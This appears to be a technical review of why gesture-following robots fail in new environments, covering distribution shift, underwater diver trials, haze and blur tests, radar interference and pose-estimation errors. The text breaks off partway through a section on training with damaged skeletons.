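# Gesture-following robots in unfamiliar environments: why they fail and how far they have been tested

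## How gesture-following robots work and what counts as unfamiliar

A gesture-following robot detects the movements of a person's hands, arms or upper body through a camera or another sensor, matches them to one of a set of known signals, and responds with an action. Engineers build such robots for places where speech works poorly or not at all, such as noisy factories, under water or in space. Most use a small set of signals, such as a raised hand to stop the robot, a beckoning arm to call it over, or a pointed finger to show it which object to fetch. Most recent systems learn these signals from recordings of particular people, made in particular rooms with a particular camera. Published results often don't show how the robot will behave with other people or in other places.

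### From a raised hand to a halted robot

A person might raise a hand to stop an approaching robot. *SocioGesture* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a humanoid greeter robot handles this command on its onboard computer, in enough detail to trace the process from end to end.

The camera first captures 30 colour images a second. Some robots use a camera that also measures distance. *A review on deep learning for vision-based hand detection* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2026) covers 91 papers, of which 57 use only colour images and 34 add depth. In the greeter robot, a detector then draws a box around every person in each image, and a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that each person keeps one identity.

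The pose estimator, a model that finds the body's joints in an image, then takes the boxed part of the picture and returns a skeleton, which is the person's pose written as joint coordinates. Here the skeleton has 53 joints, 11 in the upper body and 42 in the hands, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later stages receive only this skeleton, so clothing and wallpaper drop out of the data. This is the main attraction of skeletons, but it also means that later stages can't use the image to correct a wrist the pose estimator misplaced.

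The classifier receives 16 frames of skeleton data at a time, about half a second. Nine numbers describe each joint in each frame: its position, its confidence, its movement since the last frame, the line to its neighbouring joint, and the change in that line. The classifier turns these roughly 7,600 numbers into one score per gesture, and a softmax function rescales the scores to positive values that add up to 1. The first version of the system has seven classes, including "come", "stop" and "phone call". It is a closed-set classifier, which means it must assign every input to one of its training classes, whatever the person is doing. Fu and colleagues reduce this limitation slightly by including "idle" and "scratch head" as classes.

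In the last step, the robot halts if "stop" has the highest score and that score exceeds 0.7, the confidence threshold below which the robot does not act on a gesture. The computation from detection to classification takes 25 milliseconds for one person, less than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames, and 42 milliseconds for three. In a live test, five people who had contributed no training data each made the stop gesture three times. The system recognised all 15 gestures, and the robot halted for 14. The score for the other was probably below the threshold, since Fu and colleagues give that as the main cause of failed responses.

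Other designs change one step of this process. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) presents a simpler one, in which an open hand makes a person-following robot wait. An off-the-shelf hand tracker extracts 21 points, a small classifier picks one of three gestures, and the system sends the command only after five identical outputs in a row. This filters out brief errors but not persistent ones, such as when bad lighting produces the same wrong answer in every frame.

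A bigger change is to drop the skeleton and have an image encoder turn the video directly into a list of learned features. A classifier works from those features, which still contain information about the background. Käs, Burenko and colleagues (2025), in *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition*, compared the two approaches on four-second clips of 15 classes of movement. Both passed 90% accuracy, with the skeleton about four points ahead. They also tried Gemini Flash 2.0, a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about what it sees). Given only written descriptions of the gestures, it chose correctly 42.1% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

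"Stop" needs very little grounding, the step of working out which object, place or person a gesture refers to. The robot has to settle whose hand counts, and that is all. "Bring me that" needs much more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GIVE*, take the base, middle and tip of the index finger from a pose estimator and stretch the finger by a factor K:

mid′ = base + K(mid − base)

tip′ = mid′ + K(tip − mid)

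The robot uses the positions of a person's joints to compute a ray across the image, which should pass through the intended object. Any error in locating the finger joints puts the ray further off target as it gets farther from the hand.

The greeter robot goes from "stop" to halting by a fixed rule that a programmer wrote. GIVE instead uses a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into robot actions. This policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction as input and produces robot movements. The images come from a wrist camera and from a head camera, whose images have the hand skeleton and the ray drawn on top. Once the hand has held still for a second, a vision-language model adds a sentence or two about the gesture and the task. The policy outputs a series of target poses for the arm, six numbers each, plus one number for the gripper.

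### The 2022 review and its one sentence

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) survey this whole chain, from the human gesture through recognition to the robot's reaction, in *Hand and Arm Gesture-based Human-Robot Interaction*. They report that reactions the robot has learned perform outstandingly, but add that the research they cover builds on "desired scenarios rather than the unfamiliar environment".

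That line is a single sentence of judgement by Wang and colleagues, which is weaker evidence than a finding about the field. They do not count how many studies tested a robot somewhere new, and they do not define "unfamiliar". Their summary table sorts 17 works by application, such as industrial collaboration, elder care and transport, and has no column for test conditions. Two of the 17 concern robots that take commands from divers and from astronauts, so "desired" more likely means a setting that the designers had picked beforehand than an easy one.

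The review separately names two other problems, robustness to noise and work with several people, since the robot has only one partner in the four industrial studies that Wang and colleagues cite. These problems are distinct from unfamiliar environments. For example, a robot could cope well with a new building and still fail when a second worker walks into view.

Jalayer and colleagues, whose search ran to April 2025, still list weak generalisation from one dataset to another among the gaps they found, along with too few scenarios with several users. Their evidence is narrower in one respect, because they included only camera-based deep learning work centred on the hands.

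### Distribution shift

"Unfamiliar" needs a sharper meaning before anyone can test for it. Write x for an input, say half a second of skeleton, y for the correct label, and h for the classifier. Let P be the probability distribution that the training pairs (x, y) come from, and Q the distribution of the pairs that the robot meets in use. Let the loss ℓ be 0 when the classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. The expected errors are then

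R_P(h) = E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)]

R_Q(h) = E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)]

where E_P and E_Q are averages over pairs drawn from P and from Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. The generalisation gap is R_Q(h) − R_P(h), or equally the accuracy under familiar conditions minus the accuracy under stated new ones.

Training lowers the average loss on a sample from P and makes no use of Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. For example, the inputs might look exactly as before while every label has flipped. So a claim that a robot "generalises" is always a claim about a particular kind of change, and there are four kinds to distinguish.

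In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the meaning of any given input stays the same. For example, a raised hand still means stop, but the camera now records it against low sun, in a thick glove, or from knee height.

An environment can be unfamiliar because some gestures are rarer or more common than in training, even if each gesture looks the same. This can make a classifier's outputs less reliable even when its error rates don't change. For example, a classifier might detect 95% of stop gestures and mistake 1% of everything else for one. If half of the test windows show a stop gesture, about 99% of its "stop" outputs are correct. In a corridor where only one window in 200 shows a stop gesture, the same classifier would produce 95 correct "stop" outputs and 199 false ones in every 20,000 windows.

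*Changed meanings.* The same x can also call for a different y, which the textbook calls concept shift, and a sharper camera does not help with this. Gesture vocabularies conflict in this way. For example, the robot in *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) responds to a raised hand by driving towards the person.

*Unknown classes.* The person makes a gesture that has no label in the training set. The classifier should make no prediction, but a closed-set classifier has to choose one of its known classes, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that it can do so with high confidence. Yang and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes, whereas the textbook reserves it for changes in how often the known classes occur.

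Even within one site, the input alone may not determine the label. *Gesture Matters* (2026), on pedestrians who signal to self-driving cars, points out that a raised hand can mean "stop" or be a greeting, depending on details of the movement. If the skeleton is too coarse to capture those details, the same x can mean "stop" on one occasion and "greeting" on another. The definitions above allow for this because they treat y as a draw from a probability distribution given x, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does for the same reason. The probability of each meaning can also change gradually between sites, so that most raised hands may be greetings at a reception desk but orders to stop on a loading dock.

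### What an average hides

A single accuracy figure can conceal a shift that the test set already contains. Say a robot recognises gestures with 95% accuracy in clear scenes and 50% in hazy ones, and 10% of the test set is hazy. The reported accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

which looks respectable. A robot at a site where haze is the normal condition, as it can be for underwater robots, gets 50%.

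*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, describes them in general terms by treating the training data and the test data as mixtures of domains (hospitals, regions, cameras) with different weights. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracy in each domain, so it depends on the weights chosen. In the satellite-image example, a model labels land use correctly 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

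The weights can also affect which improvements a team works on. In the haze example, raising accuracy in clear scenes from 95% to 98% lifts the headline figure by 2.7 points, while raising accuracy in haze from 50% to 80% lifts it by 3. A team that looks only at the headline figure would rate the two improvements about equally, though only the second makes the robot usable at the hazy site.

Reporting separate results for clear and hazy scenes would expose the problem, but only if the test includes haze. Koh and colleagues distinguish changes in the proportions of domains seen in training from the appearance of a new domain. A smoke-filled stairwell may be a new domain, and reweighting the clear and hazy results would not predict how well a robot performs there.

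### Seven ways for a setting to be new

The formal categories describe changes in the data. Someone planning a test needs to know what might change in the world, and the two lists do not match exactly.

| What is new | What it can do to a raised "stop" hand | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Glare or clutter surrounds the same arm | Inputs |
| Sensor | A lower camera cuts the hand off at the edge of the image | Inputs |
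| Person | Someone with a stiff shoulder lifts the hand only to chest height | Inputs |
| Gesture vocabulary | Local staff raise a hand for "come", or cross their arms for "stop" | Meanings, unknown classes |
| Task layout | A stack of crates hides the arm, and the robot now needs more room to halt | Inputs, and the movement required |
| Number of people | Two hands go up, one of them to greet a colleague | Inputs, frequencies, meanings |
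| People's response to the robot | The robot halts late, so the person waves both arms | Any of the four |

The first three rows are the familiar ones. *Statistically-Informed Multimodal (Domain Adaptation by Transfer) Learning Framework* (2025), a paper on industrial robots, attributes changes in input to the person, the environment or the sensor, and warns that changes that look trivial to people can lower accuracy. Success on one row is also poor evidence of success on another. Koh and colleagues point to image models that cope with artificially corrupted pictures but perform poorly on pictures from a different dataset.

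Unlike the other kinds of change, a new task layout can leave gesture recognition unaffected. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) classify changes to a robot's task by whether they alter the camera images, the instruction or the movement an expert would make. A new camera angle alters only the images, but moving the object also alters the movement, so the robot may read the gesture correctly and still reach for the wrong spot.

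Practical reasons often keep researchers from testing different numbers of people. Käs and colleagues recorded up to three people in a frame but ran their comparison only on clips of one person, because the vision-language model worked without a person detector.

The last row is the hardest to capture in a dataset. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts approving people by their shoes, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords. A robot can also change the behavior of the people it observes. A person it ignores will gesture bigger or faster, or give up and step out of the way, so Q depends partly on the robot. Recorded gestures seldom include these reactions. *FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) collected commands for a rescue robot using a script that showed each participant the next gesture to perform and took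 the picture automatically after a delay. No robot was present, so the pictures don't show how people react when a robot misunderstands them.

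## New places, lighting and sensor conditions

New places and sensors mostly bring covariate shift, in which the images change but the meanings of the gestures do not. For example, a raised hand that means "stop" may appear against crowded shelves instead of a white wall, in weaker light, from farther away or from a lower angle. A recogniser can fail because it learned to use something other than the gesture, such as the wall, or because the new conditions remove details it needs, such as the outline of a finger.

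### Backgrounds and random splits

Suppose an engineer records "stop" mostly in front of a white wall and "come" mostly in front of a shelf, so that the background matches the gesture in 95% of clips. If hand shape alone would allow only 90% accuracy, the classifier makes fewer errors by using the background, and because training reduces average error, it pushes the classifier towards doing so. In a new building the background no longer indicates the gesture, so a classifier that relies on it is right half the time when the two gestures are equally common.

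Splitting the recordings at random hides this problem because the same people and places appear in both training and test. The wall matches the gesture in 95% of the test clips too, so the engineer reports 95% accuracy. A held-out-place test, which uses only locations absent from training, would have given 50%.

A new background can also cause errors when the backgrounds in training gave no clue to the correct sign. *Signing Outside the Studio* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2022) cut the signers out of 629 sign-language test videos with plain backdrops and pasted them, with their signs unchanged, in front of indoor and outdoor photographs. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra signs divided by the number of signs in the correct transcript. It rose from 22.3% to 67.5% for a leading model, and from 33.2% to 101.2% for a simpler one (extra signs can push it above 100%). The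 models could not have learned to identify signs from the plain backdrop, which was the same for every sign, but training also never penalised them for reacting to a busy one.

Oh and colleagues cut the leading model's error rate from 67.5% to 30.5% by blending each training video with one of only ten photographs. With 10,000 photographs and an added component that separates the signer from the scene, the rate fell to 23.1%, close to the original figure. The test photographs came from a different collection than the training photographs. The blending didn't involve cutting out the signers, so rough edges around the pasted signers can't explain most of the original loss.

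This is good evidence that varied backgrounds help with new backgrounds, but weaker evidence that they help in new places, because pasting in a photograph doesn't change the light on the person or the position of the camera. The problem also extends beyond gesture recognition. In *Mask World Model* (2026), a new tablecloth disrupted robot arms more than new lighting or new object colours did.

### The CADDY diver trials

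The most detailed test of a gesture-following robot in new places comes from CADDY, a European project in which an underwater robot assisted divers. *CADDY Underwater Stereo-Vision Dataset for Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (Gomez Chavez, Ranieri and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from three locations, divided into eight scenarios by light, water and movement. Three scenarios come from the open sea at Biograd na Moru in Croatia, one of them with haze and strong currents. Four come from an indoor pool at the Brodarski Institute in Zagreb, with light ranging from bright to very dim. The last comes from an outdoor pool in Genoa, where the images have a strong blue tint. The divers wore gloves with a differently coloured stripe on each finger, which helps recognition unless the water alters the colours.

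In 2021, Gomez Chavez, Ranieri and colleagues, in *Underwater Vision-Based Gesture Recognition*, used 18,478 of these images, covering 16 gestures, to compare five methods. One is a random forest that uses features people chose in advance, such as corners and edges. The other four are deep networks that learn their own features. One of these, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions of the image that might contain a hand and then classifies each region.

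The team trained each method four times, once on all eight scenarios and once on recordings from each location alone. They then tested each single-location version on every scenario it had not been trained on.

| Method | Trained on all scenarios | Biograd only | Genoa only | Brodarski only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered forest | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 image classifier | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
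| SSD detector | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Deformable Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Mean images per gesture* | *1,156* | *338* | *415* | *222* |

The comparison changes several things at once, so the fall from 0.98 to about 0.5 may not be due to the new place alone.

The all-scenario version trained on roughly two and a half to four and a half times as many images per gesture as the single-location versions. Its reported 1,156 images per gesture seem to include the validation and test images, since 18,478 divided by 16 is about 1,155. If so, the training shares described in the article, 70% for the all-scenario version and 80% for the single-location versions, give about 809 training images per gesture, compared with 270, 332 and 178.

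It also had an easier test, a random split within each scenario, so every test image came from a pool or stretch of sea that was also in the training data. The images come in stereo pairs, taken at the same instant by lenses 24 cm apart, and Gomez Chavez and colleagues don't report whether both images in a pair stayed on the same side of the split. The two Brodarski scenarios used for training contain only nine of the 16 gestures, so a network that recognised the pool could rule out the other seven.

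Because of those missing gestures, the Brodarski-only version also chose among nine classes, while the others chose among 16. The data file lists the scenario and gesture for each image but not the diver, so some of the drop may come from divers whose hands were not in the training images.

The amount of data can't fully explain the results, however. Of the three single-location versions, the Genoa one had the most images per gesture, yet Faster R-CNN did worst with it. Genoa supplied only one scenario, with one kind of light, which suggests that variety also matters. A fairer experiment would use the same number of images per gesture in every version, drawn from one, two or three locations, and test them all at a fourth.

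The results for individual scenarios are more informative than the overall scores, one of which is inconsistent with them. Faster R-CNN trained on Biograd scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on each of the six scenarios left out of its training, but its overall score is 0.59. A weighted average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the overall score was either calculated another way or contains an error. On individual scenarios, the Biograd version scored 17 to 25 points lower than the version trained on everything, rather than the 39 points suggested by the overall scores. The Genoa version scored 36 to 49 points lower, and the Brodarski version 11 to 50.

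The same figures give reason to doubt that "place" is a single condition, because poor light in a familiar pool seems to have lowered scores about as much as a move to the sea. The Brodarski version scored 0.85 on bright but blurred images from its own pool, 0.68 on very dim images from that pool, and 0.65 to 0.71 in the open sea. The Biograd version scored 0.74 in haze and currents at Biograd and up to 0.82 in the Zagreb pool. The mix of gestures differs between scenarios, so small differences in score mean little.

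As Gomez Chavez and colleagues point out, the hand-engineered method lost less performance than the deep networks, but it started lower. It beat Faster R-CNN only in the Genoa column.

The study shows that a score of 0.98 on a random split poorly predicts performance at a site outside the training data. It can't show how well the obvious remedy, recording at varied sites, prepares a robot for a new one, because no unseen site was left to test the version trained on all of them. *Beyond Physical Labels* (2026), on recognising gestures from WiFi signals, states that methods that learn from several sites need the new site to resemble them, and fail when the difference is too large and no other knowledge is available.

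### Haze, blur and brightness

In another test, the CADDY team took the versions trained on all scenarios and artificially degraded the test images, without adding degraded images to the training data. The hand, the diver and the background stayed the same, so this test avoids most of the confusion in the location experiment.

Their haze model calculates what the camera would record at each pixel:

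I = J·t_J + B(1 − t_B), with t = exp(−βz)

J is the original image, B is the ambient light in the water, and z is the distance to the object, which the team estimated from the stereo pair. The coefficient β sets how fast light fades with distance. The first term is light from the hand that reaches the camera, and the second is light that the water scatters into the camera's view. Each term has its own t because the two kinds of light fade at different rates.

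For light from the hand, the team set β to 0.5 per metre for red, 0.15 for green and 0.90 for blue. At 3 m, the surviving fractions are

red: exp(−0.5 × 3) = exp(−1.5) ≈ 22%

green: exp(−0.15 × 3) = exp(−0.45) ≈ 64%

blue: exp(−0.90 × 3) = exp(−2.7) ≈ 7%

The formula also shows why haze makes fingers hard to separate. Take two neighbouring points at the same distance, one on a finger stripe and one on the glove, with original brightnesses J₁ and J₂. The scattered light is the same for both, so it cancels out when one subtracts them:

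I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t_J

A stripe that differs from the glove only in its blue component keeps 7% of its contrast at 3 m and less than 0.5% at 6 m. A classifier that relies on the colour of the stripes loses most of the information it uses, while the shape of the hand is still visible in green.

| Test images | Hand-engineered forest | ResNet-50 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Deformable Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
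| Original | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Haze, ocean water | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Haze, coastal water | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mild blur | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Strong blur | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Half brightness | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Double brightness | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The hand-engineered method lost the fewest points in the location experiment but did worst in coastal haze and strong blur. A team that tested only one kind of change could pick the wrong method. Doubling the brightness did more harm than halving it, probably because bright areas reach the sensor's maximum and lose detail.

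The team also tried a simpler haze, which blends the image with one uniform colour at two strengths. Their formula and results are inconsistent about which strength is heavier, so only the range of scores is useful. Faster R-CNN scored between 0.76 and 0.91, and the hand-engineered method between 0.03 and 0.29.

Simulated degradation can show which conditions a recogniser can't handle, and it costs far less than a field trial, but it can miss the conditions of a particular site. For example, the coefficients above dim blue light most, whereas the real recordings from Genoa have a strong blue tint. In the 2016 sea trial at Biograd, rough water moved the diver and the robot, which both blurred the images and shook the view. The robot misread a "take a photo" gesture there, though a later check on the order of the gestures caught the mistake.

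More recent systems often classify hand landmarks (the joints of a hand skeleton) instead of pixels, but they too do worse in live use. *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.9% accuracy on held-out landmark data. In live tests, the robot recognised 100 of 112 gestures (89%) from divers in a swimming pool and 60 of 74 (81%) in a laboratory tank, where the robot was under water and the person stood outside the tank. The water is only part of the reason, because eight of the 26 errors involved one two-handed gesture, which people often began by forming a different command with one hand. Without that gesture, combined live accuracy rises from 86% to 90%.

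### Interference with a radar sensor

Robots can avoid lighting problems by detecting gestures with radar instead of a camera. Radar works in the dark and doesn't record anyone's face. *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees* (Song, Kianoush and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm built to respond to nine gestures detected this way. The radar measures the distance, speed and direction of moving objects, and a small neural network classifies up to 50 frames of these measurements at a time.

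The team began with about 2,000 samples per gesture from a tightly controlled laboratory, with only a hand above the sensor. Training results looked very promising, but when the team took the radar into a realistic setting, nearby people and electronic devices interfered significantly. People were probably a problem because they move. The sensor's software filters out stationary objects such as walls and furniture, but a colleague walking past adds extra points to the same input as the hand.

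Random splits of the laboratory data could not have revealed this, because no recording contained a second person. In response, Song and colleagues recorded five participants under realistic conditions, including a setting with the robot arm behind the person, and retrained the network. They then reported 93.7% accuracy and called the system robust and ready for practical use.

The test does not support so broad a conclusion. The team trained the network on 70% of the data from the noisy environment and tested it on the other 30%, so the test measures performance in a setting the network had already learned from. They describe no separate test with new people or in a second noisy room. Recall, the share of each gesture's examples that the system detects, was 84.3%. If this is an average over the gestures, as seems likely, the system recognized some gestures much less reliably than the overall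 accuracy suggests.

The team also completed five demonstration tasks and found that the interference had no effect. In one task the robot arm was behind the person, an arrangement that was also in the training data. Recording training data where a robot will work is a sensible remedy, and it apparently succeeded here, although Song and colleagues don't report the first network's accuracy in the field for comparison. A workshop with different machines might need another round of recording.

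### Dim light and long range

Published tests of dim light are often small. *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) used a laptop camera and one operator to test hand gestures for controlling a robot dog. The system recognised 24 of 25 gestures in bright light and 21 of 25 in dim light. Even if lighting made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such comparisons. Nods and shakes of the head scored 10 out of 10 in both conditions, but that is too few trials to show that they are more reliable than hand gestures.

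The type of error matters more than the percentages. In dim light, most errors resembled one in which the system mistook an upward-pointing finger, which means "stop", for a fist, which means "move backward".

Bamani, Nissinman and colleagues (2023) offer firmer evidence, though at longer distances, in *Ultra-Range Gesture Recognition using a Web-Camera in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their recogniser scored 98.1% on its main test and 89.5% on 1,000 images taken in poor light, a condition absent from its training data.

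A camera captures less detail of a hand that is farther away. The hand's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance, so at 25 m it covers one twenty-fifth as many pixels as it does at 5 m. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a hand 10 cm across spans about 11 pixels at 5 m and about 2 at 25 m. Bamani and colleagues measured the effect of distance on three existing recognisers. All three scored around 90% at up to 5 m, but between 21% and 26% from 5 to 25 m, and they failed completely beyond 7 m.

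To recover the lost detail, the team simulated distance by blurring, sharpening and compressing images taken from 2 to 8 m, then trained a network to restore the originals. A second network classified the restored images. Restoration raised accuracy on real test images from 92.6% to 98.1%, so training on simulated defects helped with real ones. Other restoration methods lowered accuracy to between 80.3% and 89.3%, although some of their images looked good enough to the eye, because an image can look sharper and still have lost the edges that separate one gesture from another.

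The test behind the 98.1% is stronger than most because its 10,109 images come from people and environments absent from training. However, the training data covered the full range of test distances, up to 25 m, and the team found that images from up to 8 m were not enough for long-range recognition. In live trials, a robot dog responded correctly to 98% of gestures outdoors, 97% indoors and 94% in a courtyard, with 100 gestures in each place. Some of the outdoor trials reached 28 m, slightly beyond the training range.

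*DiG-Net* (Bamani Beeri, Nissinman and Sintov, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extended the range to 30 m and added moving gestures. It estimates the distance z at each pixel and multiplies the image features by exp(ηz), where η is an attenuation coefficient. This reverses the kind of exponential fading in the haze model. It can amplify a weak signal, but it can't restore detail the camera never captured. Training also requires a clearer separation between gestures when the person is far away. Removing the distance-correction module lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 88.9%.

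The 97.3% is harder to interpret than the earlier 98.1%. Bamani Beeri and colleagues recorded 458 test videos in environments separate from the training data, but they don't state that the people were new. They also say the comparison followed cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the data into training and test parts, so it is unclear how much of the figure comes from new places alone. In separate tests, the system scored 96.8% indoors, 93.1% in bright sun, 91.5% under an overcast sky, 90.1% with severe artificial clutter, and 88.3% with severe artificial blur and fog. The losses are modest, but the training data already included artificial changes in brightness, contrast and noise, so some of the test conditions were partly familiar.

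### Describing movement without a viewpoint

Changing the camera angle alters the skeleton even when the image is clear. An arm of length L at an angle θ to the camera's line of sight appears to have length L sin θ. At 10 degrees, pointing almost straight at the camera, the arm appears at 17% of its full length, while from the side it appears at full length. A classifier trained only on the first view has little basis for treating the second as the same gesture.

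One approach is to describe each gesture by properties that don't depend on where the person appears. Joshi and Sattar (2025), in *One-Shot Gesture Recognition for Underwater Diver-To-Robot Communication*, measure the positions of a diver's joints relative to the centre of the torso, draw the path they follow, and compare its shape with a single stored demonstration of each gesture. Some of their shape measures stay the same when the path moves, changes size or rotates within the image, so it makes no difference if a current carries the diver sideways.

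The reported accuracy is 98% on three gestures and 89% on a larger set. The team generated the 600 examples behind the 98% figure by altering a small number of real recordings, so the figure reflects how well the method handles those alterations more than how well it handles unfamiliar water. The method also works only in two dimensions. If the robot swims round to the diver's side, a circle drawn by the diver looks like a narrow ellipse, and the method does not correct for this.

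Three-dimensional tracking allows a more complete solution. Verduyn, Vochten and De Schutter (2025), in *Enhancing Hand Palm Motion Gesture Recognition by Eliminating Reference Frame Bias*, used a hand-held tracker instead of a camera. Write its position and orientation at time t as a matrix T(t). Moving the measuring equipment multiplies every T(t) on the left by the same matrix A, and holding the tracker differently multiplies it on the right by a matrix B. The movement between two moments, T(t₁)⁻¹T(t₂), then becomes

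(A T(t₁) B)⁻¹ (A T(t₂) B) = B⁻¹ T(t₁)⁻¹ T(t₂) B

A has cancelled out, so the position of the equipment no longer matters. B remains, but any rigid movement is a rotation about some axis and a slide along it, like the motion of a screw, and B changes neither the angle of the rotation nor the length of the slide. Descriptions built from such quantities stay the same however the user stands or holds the tracker.

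Verduyn and colleagues made 35 recordings of seven gestures and artificially turned them into 420 by changing the viewpoint, altering the speed and removing the second half of movements. Their best method classified every test example correctly. A competing method also scored 100% when only the viewpoint or the grip changed, but 28.6% when viewpoint, grip and speed all changed and data were missing. The best method is mathematically guaranteed to be unaffected by a change of viewpoint, so its perfect score mainly confirms that it tolerates noise and incomplete movements. The test doesn't show how well the method works with new people, because every test example derives from the same 35 recordings.

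In a live demonstration, a user walked around and held the tracker in different ways while controlling a robot arm. The system recognised 18 of 21 gestures and never acted on an unintended one. It missed two gestures and mistook a third, probably made too fast, for the stop signal.

This approach can't distinguish a sweep to the left from a sweep to the right, because its description of a movement stays the same however the user turns. Verduyn and colleagues therefore had to use a straight movement for "go left" and a circular one for "go right", and they recommend the method for commands that don't refer to a direction, such as "start" or "open gripper". It would be a poor choice for pointing. A camera-based version would also need accurate 3D joint positions, which are harder to obtain in haze, in dim light or at long range.

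## Missing and noisy body joints

A skeleton leaves out clothing and background, and lighting affects it only by changing where the pose estimator puts the joints. *SynPanZ* (2026), a paper on tracking chimpanzee poses, cites strong evidence from research on people that recognisers using skeletons work better than those using colour images when the people, backgrounds, lighting or viewpoints are new, as long as the pose estimator is reliable. For chimpanzees, recognisers using skeletons do worse than those using images, perhaps because pose estimators have trouble finding the animals' joints.

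The pose estimator is also a trained model, so it can suffer from distribution shift. A new place can still make the robot misread a gesture if the estimator puts a wrist in the wrong position.

### How pose estimators fail

*PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 versions of 15 pose-estimation methods on photographs degraded in ten ways, each at five strengths. A predicted skeleton counts as correct if its joints are close enough to the true ones, relative to the person's size. The score is the average of the results over ten levels of strictness.

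The largest version of ViTPose scored highest on clean photographs, at 78.8. It scored 65.0 on degraded photographs and 58.9 with blur and noise alone. The weakest model, which uses a small network designed for devices with little computing power, scored 62.0 on clean photographs, 41.5 on degraded ones and 32.7 with blur and noise alone. A robot that has to process 30 images a second may need a model closer to the small one.

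Motion blur and random pixel noise reduced the accuracy of human pose estimates the most, while extra brightness and blank patches had less effect. Blur especially affects gestures because the hand is often the fastest-moving part of the body. Raising the input resolution does not reliably help. For one model, it raised the score on clean images from 71.8 to 73.1 but lowered the score on degraded images from 52.3 to 51.2. These tests cover 17 joints of the body and head but none in the fingers.

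Overall scores are also a poor measure of how well a model places hidden joints. Fan (2026), in *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP*, scored visible and hidden joints separately. For a large ViTPose model on everyday photographs, the typical error in elbow angle was 14.9 degrees when the elbow was visible and 28.0 degrees when it was hidden. Only about one in eight of the labelled joints in these photographs is hidden, so a model can do well overall and still place hidden arms badly. Some of the error may come from the labels, since the people who made them had to guess where the hidden joints were.

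Fan also found that precision scores were 0.19 to 0.47 lower for hidden joints than for all joints, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the hidden-joint score counts people with no hidden joints as misses. In the everyday photographs, only 56% of people have a hidden joint, so even a perfect model would score about 0.56. The overall score has no such ceiling, so the bias does not cancel out in the comparison, contrary to Fan's argument. The angle errors don't have this problem.

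### How one wrong joint spreads

Many classifiers also use features computed from the joint positions, and these pass errors on. In symbols, the nine numbers that the greeter robot's classifier receives for each joint in frame t are

x(t) = [p(t), c(t), p(t) − p(t−1), b(t), b(t) − b(t−1)]

b(t) = p(t) − p_parent(t)

Here p is the joint's position, c is its confidence, and b is its "bone", the line to the joint from its neighbour nearer the trunk. For example, the wrist's bone is the forearm.

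Suppose a person holds a raised hand still, with the elbow at (0.50, 0.60) and the wrist at (0.50, 0.40). The pose estimator puts the wrist 0.20 too far to the right in frame 2 only.

| Frame | Wrist position | Wrist movement | Forearm | Change in forearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.20) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.20, 0) | (0.20, −0.20) | (0.20, 0) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.40) | (−0.20, 0) | (0, −0.20) | (−0.20, 0) |

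One wrong coordinate has produced six wrong numbers, two of them in frame 3, where the pose estimator made no mistake. If the bases of five fingers are attached to the wrist, each adds three more wrong numbers, for a total of 21. The forearm seems to grow by 41%, swing through 45 degrees and swing back within a fifteenth of a second, so the data for a still hand now include some of the sideways movement of a wave.

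Small errors grow in the same way. If the errors are independent across joints and frames, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the error is √2σ for a movement or a bone and 2σ for the change of a bone.

When an error lasts for the whole half-second window, the wrist's recorded position is wrong throughout, but its movement is zero, as it should be for a still hand. The movement features therefore give no sign of the error.

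### Training on damaged skeletons

Fu and colleagues prepared their classifier for missing joints by training it on two copies of each example, one almost intact and one damaged. The damaged copy was missing both hands, one arm with its hand, the hands for a stretch of frames, or a random set of joints. For each missing joint, they set the confidence to 0, replaced the coordinates with random noise and recomputed the other features, so that the damage spread as in the example above.

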